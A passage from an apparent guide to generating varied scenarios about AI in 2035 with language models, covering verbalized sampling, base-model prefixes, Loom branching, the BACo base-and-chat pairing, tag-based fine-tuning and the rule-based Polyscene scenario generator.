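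A later test was less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) concludes that Verbalized Sampling performs about as well as asking for all the answers in one list, or worse. When the models could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, Llama 8B covered 94% of the possible answers when asked for probabilities and 92% when not. GPT-4o covered 87% with probabilities and 93% without.

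The two papers' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. In both, a plain list does well on short factual questions, and Zhang and colleagues found that adding probabilities helped only slightly there (67% of correct answers with them, 64% without). Their evidence for a larger gain comes from stories and poems, which are closer to scenarios. Trying a plain list first is sensible, and adding probabilities takes little extra effort.

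### What the stated probabilities mean

The 0.08 beside the loss-of-control scenario could mean that the model would write that scenario in 8 of 100 separate requests, that 8% of texts about AI in 2035 describe a loss of control, or that a loss of control has an 8% chance of happening.

The evidence suggests that the probabilities a model lists don't match how often it would give each answer in separate requests. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) had a model choose travel destinations, either by naming one at a time or by listing many with probabilities. The lists contained 34 or 35 destinations, while the single choices were concentrated on very few, and the two sets of probabilities differed greatly. A model can therefore assign a probability of 0.08 to a future that it would almost never write when asked for just one.

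Zhang and colleagues tested something close to the reading about texts. They asked for a list of all the US states with a probability for each, averaged ten replies, and compared the result with how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web pages. The match was good, with a KL divergence of 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet, against 0.44 for a list that treated every state equally. They call this a proof of concept on a simple task. State names are easy to count, but nobody has a similar count of the ways that texts describe AI in 2035.

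Even a perfect match would only show what people write about. Jhang (2026) points out in *Hearsay or Fact?* that the states test compares the numbers with how often answers occur rather than with the chance that an event happens. Jhang also cites research in which the probabilities a model gave to its candidate answers often added up to more than 1, which can't be right if only one of them is correct.

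Counting a model's answers over repeated samples can give a better probability than asking the model to state one, but it doesn't always. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini's stated probabilities were overconfident and that probabilities from repeated samples were more reliable. For GPT-5.4-nano, repeated sampling gave no overall advantage.

The numbers are more useful for controlling how unusual the answers are. Zhang and colleagues told models to give only answers with a probability below some limit, and diversity generally rose as they lowered the limit. For the 2035 request, a user could add "each with a probability below 10%". On factual questions, very low limits led the models to make more mistakes and sometimes return nothing.

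### Assigning drivers and documents

A user who already knows which uncertainties matter can set them in the prompt instead of hoping the model varies them. Three uncertainties with two possible outcomes each give eight combinations ($2^3$). They might be whether the licensing law passes, whether AI progress continues, and whether a few companies or many control the best systems. The user drops any combinations that contradict themselves and makes a separate request for each of the rest.

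Planners want structurally different scenarios, and specifying each outcome in the prompt produces them more directly than sampling does. If a chat model almost never writes about a catastrophe, a user may need hundreds of samples to see one, but a single request that specifies a catastrophe should be enough. However, the user then decides how often each outcome appears in the set, so those frequencies are not evidence of how likely each outcome is.

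*SimpleStrat* offers some support for this approach. It divides the possible answers into groups and samples across them. This covered up to five times as many correct answers to questions like the one about US states. In creative writing, it produced about as much variety at temperature 0 as at temperature 1, so the variety came from the groups and not from random draws.

Assigning drivers covers only the uncertainties that the user has thought of. The user can ask for a list of possible drivers first, but a chat model may well suggest the usual ones. The model may also use the same stock plot for every combination, so that a town recovers through a community workshop whether or not the law passes.

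Asking for a particular type of document changes the form of the answer without specifying the outcome. If the prompt asks for a dated chronicle, the model should be less likely to write the usual sections on work, medicine and government. A chronicle also puts events before their consequences, whereas a news report gives the result in its headline. An insurer's annual report might focus on accidents, and a union newsletter on wages.

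Taylor's long run with Claude, which continued a list of dated quotations, shows that a strong form can take a chat model far from its default style. But Taylor supplied pages of examples, and a one-line request for a chronicle gives the model much less to imitate. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the final chat model adapted its stories to different collections much less than people did. A chat model asked for a chronicle could therefore write the usual scenario with dates added.

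No controlled test has compared document types for AI futures. The nearest evidence is about accuracy. Lu found that most chat models forecast worse when they wrote the answer as a story. A chronicle is better suited to finding events worth considering, and the user can then ask how likely each event is in a separate, plain question.

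## Writing futures with a base model, alone or paired with a chat model

Someone who wants varied futures from a base model has to write a good opening, sample many continuations and deal with a lot of bad text. Pairing the base model with its chat version may keep much of the variety while removing many of the errors.

### Writing the prefix

A prefix should settle the genre, the author and the date but leave the events open. This invented one tries to do so:

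> Annual Review of Cyber Insurance, 2035 edition
>
> Earlier editions: 2023, 2025, 2027, 2029, 2031, 2033
>
> Chapter 4: Claims involving AI systems
>
> Helen Marsh, senior claims analyst
>
> This chapter covers claims closed between 1 January and 31 December 2034. The largest of them began

The title and chapter number suggest a reference work, and the author's job suggests someone who knows how accidents happen. The list of earlier editions makes 2035 the next in a series, whereas the year alone might suggest science fiction. The last sentence breaks off before anything has happened, so the model has to supply an event.

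The final words of the prompt have a large effect. "The largest of them began" guarantees that AI caused at least one loss, and probably a big one. "The number of claims" would also allow a future with hardly any. Similarly, someone who wants a newspaper article can leave out the headline to allow a wider range of futures.

A prompt that imitates a document usually works better than one that describes a task. janus found that GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt looked like a programming tutorial on Python's sorting function. An instruction at the top can also narrow a base model's style, as it did with the *New Yorker* stories.

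A trial run of about twenty short continuations will show whether the prefix works. If half of them are set in 2023, the prefix needs stronger clues about the date. The user should keep these trial samples out of the final collection, because they influenced the choice of prefix.

### Sampling in bulk, and what goes wrong

To find out how often a model writes each kind of future, the user samples each continuation separately, using the same prefix, the same length limit and a temperature of 1. A hundred samples have about a 95% chance of including a future the model writes 3% of the time. For a future it writes 0.5% of the time, the user needs about 600 samples to have the same chance.

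Many samples will be unusable. Springer and colleagues describe many base-model outputs as low quality or off topic. Four failures are especially common or troublesome in accounts of the future.

| Failure | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same sentence about a data centre appears five times | Cut the text at the first repeat |
| Copying | A paragraph from a real 2023 report appears with a new date | Search for long exact matches |
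| Broken timeline | The insurer pays a claim before the accident happens | List the events by date and compare them |
| Change of genre | The report ends and a forum discussion begins | Cut the text where the genre changes |

Each repetition makes a base model more likely to repeat itself again, because the repeated text is evidence that the document is repetitive. Copying from training data is easiest to detect in a model such as Olmo 3, whose data is public.

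Discarding failed samples can distort the results. If disasters tend to turn the insurer's report into a thriller, discarding the thrillers also discards most of the disasters. Cutting each sample where the genre changes at least keeps the text before that point.

### Branching and pruning with Loom

Separate samples show how often things happen, but they are a slow way to explore one interesting turn of events. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes a language model as a tree of possible texts, in which every prefix has its own subtree and the familiar chat assistant appears on only some of the paths. Loom displays part of such a tree and lets the user choose which branches to extend.

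Reynolds and McDonell built a similar interface, in which each piece of text is a node and its possible continuations are its children. One view shows the tree, where the user can hide a branch or make any node the temporary root. Another shows a single path from the beginning as ordinary text. Bookmarks and tags help the user find promising nodes again.

To explore the insurance report, a user might generate four continuations of 100 tokens, open two of them and generate four more from each. Pruning means hiding or deleting the rest. A user who wants to show what the model can do should hide them rather than delete them, so that others can still look at them.

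A program can also decide where to branch. In adaptive branching, it draws different tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold. In the earlier example of the licensing vote, "passed", "rejected" and "postponed" had probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, so a threshold of 95% would open all three branches. After "the House of", the program would open only one branch if "Commons" had a probability of 97%, which avoids forcing an alternative that would probably make no sense.

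This makes unlikely outcomes easier to find, but the share of branches that contain an outcome no longer reflects its probability. Postponement now starts one branch in three, although the model would write it one time in ten. Some branches may also differ only in wording that doesn't affect the future they describe. A minister could have any of twenty plausible surnames, for example, with no difference to the law.

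Reynolds and McDonell tested their interface with five users, who wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with GPT-3. Three reported a new sense of creative freedom. The researchers also noticed that people became passive and accepted the model's direction when generating text was easy and editing it was hard, so they added ways to move text, keep separate notes and join branches. A planner could join branches to bring two causes together in one outcome.

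*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) describes a more recent interface that branches on ideas instead of words. It presents a model's answer as a series of decisions that a person can see and change. In a study with 15 people working on philosophy, poetry or AI alignment annotation, participants substantially revised what they had made with a simpler tool. For planners, a decision such as "the law fails" is a more useful branching point than a token.

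### Pairing the two models

Base-Aligned Model Collaboration (BACo), which Wang and colleagues introduced in November 2025, has a base model and its chat version write a single text together. It works as follows:

1. The chat model samples the first token.
2. At the end of each word, a router chooses which model writes next.
3. The chosen model samples from its own probabilities, given everything that both models have written.
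4. The text can end only where an end marker is the chat model's most probable next token.

The researchers start with the chat model because early tokens strongly influence the rest. They switch models only between words because the two models may divide words into tokens differently. The rule about endings helps because a chat model may stop too soon when continuing unfamiliar text.

The probability of the next token $y_t$ is:

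$$P(y_t)=w_t\,P_{\text{base}}(y_t)+(1-w_t)\,P_{\text{chat}}(y_t),\qquad w_t\in\{0,1\}$$

Since $w_t$ is always 0 or 1, BACo switches between the models and never averages them. The router can use several signals:

| Signal | When the base model writes |
|---|---|
| Probability | Its most probable next token falls below a limit, $\gamma$ |
| Entropy | Its probabilities are spread widely enough over different tokens |
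| Punctuation | Neither model is about to write punctuation or formatting |
| Function words | The next word carries content, unlike "and" or "if" |

The best router gives punctuation and formatting to the chat model and applies the probability rule to everything else. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.4. After "The licensing law had", the base model's most probable next word might have a probability of only 0.3, so the base model writes the next word. After "the House of", its top word might have a probability of 0.97, so the chat model writes instead. Raising $\gamma$ gives the base model more of the text. This resembles adaptive branching, since both methods are meant to add variety where several words could sensibly come next.

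### How well BACo works

A single setting can make any method look varied or high-quality, so Wang and colleagues compared methods across many settings. For each method, they plotted variety against quality and calculated the area under the curve, which they call coverage. They averaged coverage over the 22 pairings of 11 variety measures with two quality measures.

| Method | Coverage, wording | Coverage, meaning | Overall |
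|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Chat model | 0.269 | 0.104 | 0.186 |
| Nudging | 0.276 | 0.247 | 0.261 |
| BACo | 0.445 | 0.360 | 0.403 |

Nudging is an earlier method in which a chat model adds occasional tokens to a base model's text.

BACo supplied 33% of the best trade-offs that any method reached, less than the 39% from the chat model alone. Wang and colleagues attribute the chat model's share to high temperatures, which produced long, low-quality texts with varied wording. On measures of meaning, BACo supplied 41% and the chat model 29%.

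The choice of router mattered less than the pairing. On NoveltyBench, a test of varied answers, a router that chose at random had a coverage of 0.409 for meaning, compared with 0.452 for the best router and 0.397 for the probability rule alone. Wang and colleagues argue that random switching mostly varies the wording, and on one measure of meaning it produced none of the best trade-offs. Still, much of the gain seems to come from letting a base model write part of the text.

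Pairing two chat models didn't work. With the same router, Llama-3-8B's chat version and another Llama chat model had an overall coverage of 0.014, compared with 0.474 for the base and chat pair and 0.200 for one chat model at different temperatures. Routing between two similar chat models may change little, although this was only one pair. A planner probably can't match the base and chat pair by combining chat models from two companies.

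Four people also compared BACo with the chat model. On NoveltyBench, they gave BACo's answers an average of 4.04 out of 5 for quality, against 2.83 for the chat model's, and judged BACo more varied in 79% of comparisons. On real user requests, the quality ratings were 3.83 and 3.44, and they judged BACo more varied in 64% of comparisons. BACo's higher quality ratings are surprising because automatic quality scores for the two were about equal.

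For the long-form test, Wang and colleagues used complete stories and measured how much the turning points varied and how much the emotional intensity varied over the course of a story. BACo's stories varied more on both than the chat model's at comparable quality. However, the researchers measured quality by how predictable the text was to the chat model, which is a poor test of whether a long plot makes sense.

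The base model's share of the writing was highest near the start of a text and gradually fell. This could suit a scenario, which needs an original premise and then consistent development. But the chat model could also give an original premise a stock ending.

BACo needs both models, so it can't use a chat model whose base version is private. In the prototype, generating a text took about 23 seconds, compared with 10 for the chat model alone, and used nearly twice the memory. With the router set to strongly favour variety, texts often ended too early. The base model sometimes fell into repetition or long lists.

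### Training a chat model to keep its variety

Developers could avoid running two models by training one chat model that keeps its variety. Springer and colleagues proposed a way to do this in May 2026. Their method starts with pretraining. Another model tags each passage with things like its topic, location and main action, and the new model learns to predict the tags and then the passage.

In SFT, each example answer has tags too, but the training program ignores errors in predicting them. The model therefore learns how an assistant writes about a given subject without learning which subjects appear most often in the examples. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes tags the user doesn't see, such as Baghdad for the location, and then writes a story to fit them.

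The researchers trained three sizes of model and measured how much features such as setting and genre varied between stories:

| Parameters | Base | Ordinary SFT | SFT with tags | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The largest tagged model scored 62.3% on a set of standard benchmarks, almost the same as the 62.4% for ordinary SFT. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned models on stories with only a few types of character. Ordinary SFT reduced the variety of characters in the model's own stories, but the variety in the tagged model's stories hardly changed.

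Developers can't add this method to a finished model. When Springer and colleagues used tags only in SFT, the 1-billion-parameter model closed just 23% of the gap. All three models are also small, and none went through preference optimization, which can remove a lot of variety by itself.

The tags could help with planning if they recorded causes and outcomes. A user could then let the model generate the tag for whether the licensing law passes, or set it by hand. Nobody has yet trained such a model to write futures.

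Other methods start from a finished chat model. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores selected layers (a model's layers are its successive stages of computation) and reports more varied jokes, poems and stories of similar quality in three model families.

Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin used BACo to produce training examples in *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (August 2026). They had it write three answers to each of 4,000 writing requests and put markers around the passages that came from the base model. They then trained the chat model on these answers. The resulting model inserts the markers itself and writes more like a base model between them, so it doesn't need to be paired with one.

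To compare plots, a judge model reduced each story to a graph of characters, places and events. It then estimated how much of one graph would have to change to match another. Higher scores mean more varied plots. The table includes a simpler baseline trained on the same BACo answers without the markers.

| Model | Ordinary chat | BACo | Without markers | CreativeInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.366 | 0.374 | 0.523 | 0.545 |
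| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.442 | 0.476 | 0.456 | 0.523 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.416 | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.483 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.453 | 0.395 | 0.475 | 0.498 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.466 | – | 0.376 | 0.478 |

CreativeInstruct beat BACo by an average of 28% on plot and 29% on meaning. But the markers didn't always help. On Qwen3 32B, the simpler baseline did better on most measures of meaning, scoring 0.391 against 0.301 on one of them. Qwen3 32B has no public base version, so the researchers used examples from Qwen2.5 32B.

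The judge model rated CreativeInstruct's stories as less coherent and less relevant to the request than the ordinary chat model's in all five cases, and a planner may well care more about coherence than creativity. A separate model that scores writing quality scored CreativeInstruct higher in four of the five. Human judges found its stories more creative in 70% of comparisons but more varied in only 57%, and they disagreed too much about quality for those judgments to be useful.

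These tests also weaken the case for BACo on long texts. For two of the four models on which Sahu and colleagues could compare them, BACo's plots were less varied than the ordinary chat model's. They used a top-p of 0.9, which may have removed some of the base model's variety. Even so, someone who wants varied scenarios should test BACo on the pair of models they plan to use before relying on it.

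### A scenario exercise for AI in 2035

The proposed procedure below combines parts that researchers have tested separately, but nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure. The numbers are invented.

The team first chooses its drivers, settings and rules for rejecting failed samples. Its drivers might again be the licensing law, the pace of AI progress and who controls the best systems. Making these choices before reading any samples stops the team from adjusting the rules to favour a future it likes.

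The team then writes six prefixes: the openings of a newspaper article, an insurer's report, a union newsletter, a parliamentary inquiry, a forecaster's working notes and a chapter of a novel. It samples 100 continuations from each, without steering any of them, and keeps all 600. If, say, 230 break the rules because they repeat themselves, copy a source or never get to AI, the team labels them as failures.

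Next, it groups the other 370 by outcome and cause. A chat model can suggest the groups, and people check a random sample of its decisions. This is a reasonable job for a model, since Thennal D K and Hatzel's automatic judge usually agreed with people about which stories were alike. Five of the groups might be:

| Outcome | Cause | Samples | Most common source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict licensing, slow progress | A hospital system's error kills patients | 61 | Newspaper |
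| Strict licensing, slow progress | Large companies lobby for rules that exclude rivals | 22 | Union newsletter |
| No licensing, a few companies in control | Small developers can't afford enough chips | 48 | Inquiry |
| No licensing, progress stalls | Insurers refuse to cover AI systems | 9 | Insurer's report |
| People lose control of an AI system | Automated research outpaces safety checks | 31 | Novel |

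The team records causes because the first two groups have the same outcome but call for different preparations. The group sizes depend on the choice of prefixes, so they aren't probabilities. The insurance group has only nine samples, but it may be the most useful to a government that had thought only about regulation.

A chat model then checks each promising sample for contradictions. The team pastes the text into a new conversation and asks for a dated list of events and any pairs of statements that can't both be true. The team shouldn't ask whether the future is "realistic", since the model might reject whatever is unusual. It also shouldn't ask for an improved version, which could bring back the stock plot. People decide whether each contradiction matters and reread some of the samples that the model passed.

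Finally, people choose about five scenarios that are plausible, relevant and clearly different from one another. Several team members can choose separately before comparing lists. If they edit or extend a scenario, they keep the original next to the new version.

The team publishes the prefixes, the checkpoint name, the settings and all 600 samples, with a reason for each rejection. Readers can then see how much the team's selection shaped the final set. If three of the five final scenarios are catastrophes, for example, readers can check whether catastrophes made up 8% or 60% of the usable samples.

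### Listing futures from rules

A future that the model writes once in a thousand samples has about a 55% chance of not appearing in 600 samples ($0.999^{600}$), so its absence is very weak evidence that the model never writes it. Polyscene, which Abdelwahed and colleagues published in October 2026, can show that a future is unreachable under a given set of rules, but it doesn't use a language model to write its scenarios.

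An analyst first describes the present situation and the events that could change it. Each event has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow. The analyst also lists what each actor wants, the organization's concerns, the drivers, and the outcome the organization expects. Lastly, the analyst sets a budget, the largest number of events allowed in one scenario.

The program searches every permitted sequence within the budget. It rejects sequences that contradict themselves, leave the organization's concerns unchanged or end as expected. Each actor must also have a reason for what it does, and the events must be connected. The program then returns one scenario for each combination of driver values that the remaining sequences reach.

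A simplified version of the Shell case has two drivers, whether the oil cartel stays united and whether war breaks out. With a budget of three events, 14 sequences are possible, including the empty one, and two remain. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies its ally, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows. A future with both a war and a divided cartel takes four events, so it appears only with a larger budget.

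Abdelwahed and colleagues applied the program to possible wars between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. They defined 65 kinds of event and used news data to describe relations on 1 January 2021. The 15 pairs of countries allow $2^{15}=32{,}768$ combinations of war and peace, and the program reached eight of them when limited to five events.

Five pairs of countries went to war in at least one of the eight scenarios. Three of those wars had broken out in reality by the start of 2026: Russia against Ukraine, Iran against Israel, and Iran against the United States. Wars between Iran and Ukraine and between Russia and the United States had not. None of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in every scenario had gone to war in reality.

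If someone had picked five pairs at random, the chance of including all three wars would have been about 2%:

$$\binom{5}{3}\Big/\binom{15}{3}=\frac{10}{455}\approx0.022$$

The researchers chose the countries and wrote the rules after the wars had happened, which makes the result look stronger than it is. They present the case as an illustration, not an independent test.

A scenario can also reach the correct outcome by an odd route. In the scenario for Russia's invasion, Ukraine asks Iran for support and threatens Russia before Russia attacks. Polyscene returns only one route to each outcome, so the analyst might see only an odd one.

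In the second case, a manufacturer depended on the Suez Canal. The program's scenarios included ships taking another route while the canal stayed open, as happened after attacks in the Red Sea from December 2023, but in the scenarios the ships diverted because of a blockage that the authorities later cleared. The program also missed the factory stoppages of January 2024, because its rules required too many events before a production line could stop. Raising the limit from five events to seven added no new outcomes for this route.

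The rules can leave out possibilities. When drought restricted the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across the country by rail. The program couldn't produce that response because its rules didn't include a railway. Its coverage is complete only for the events in the rules and the chosen budget.

Abdelwahed and colleagues write that a language model's scenarios aren't guaranteed to meet their criteria. Sampling is still useful for finding events an analyst might leave out, such as insurers refusing to cover AI systems. A team could add causes found in base-model samples to Polyscene's rules and run the program on its three drivers. If the program produces a combination of events that none of the samples describe, the team can write a new prefix in which those events have already happened and sample again.
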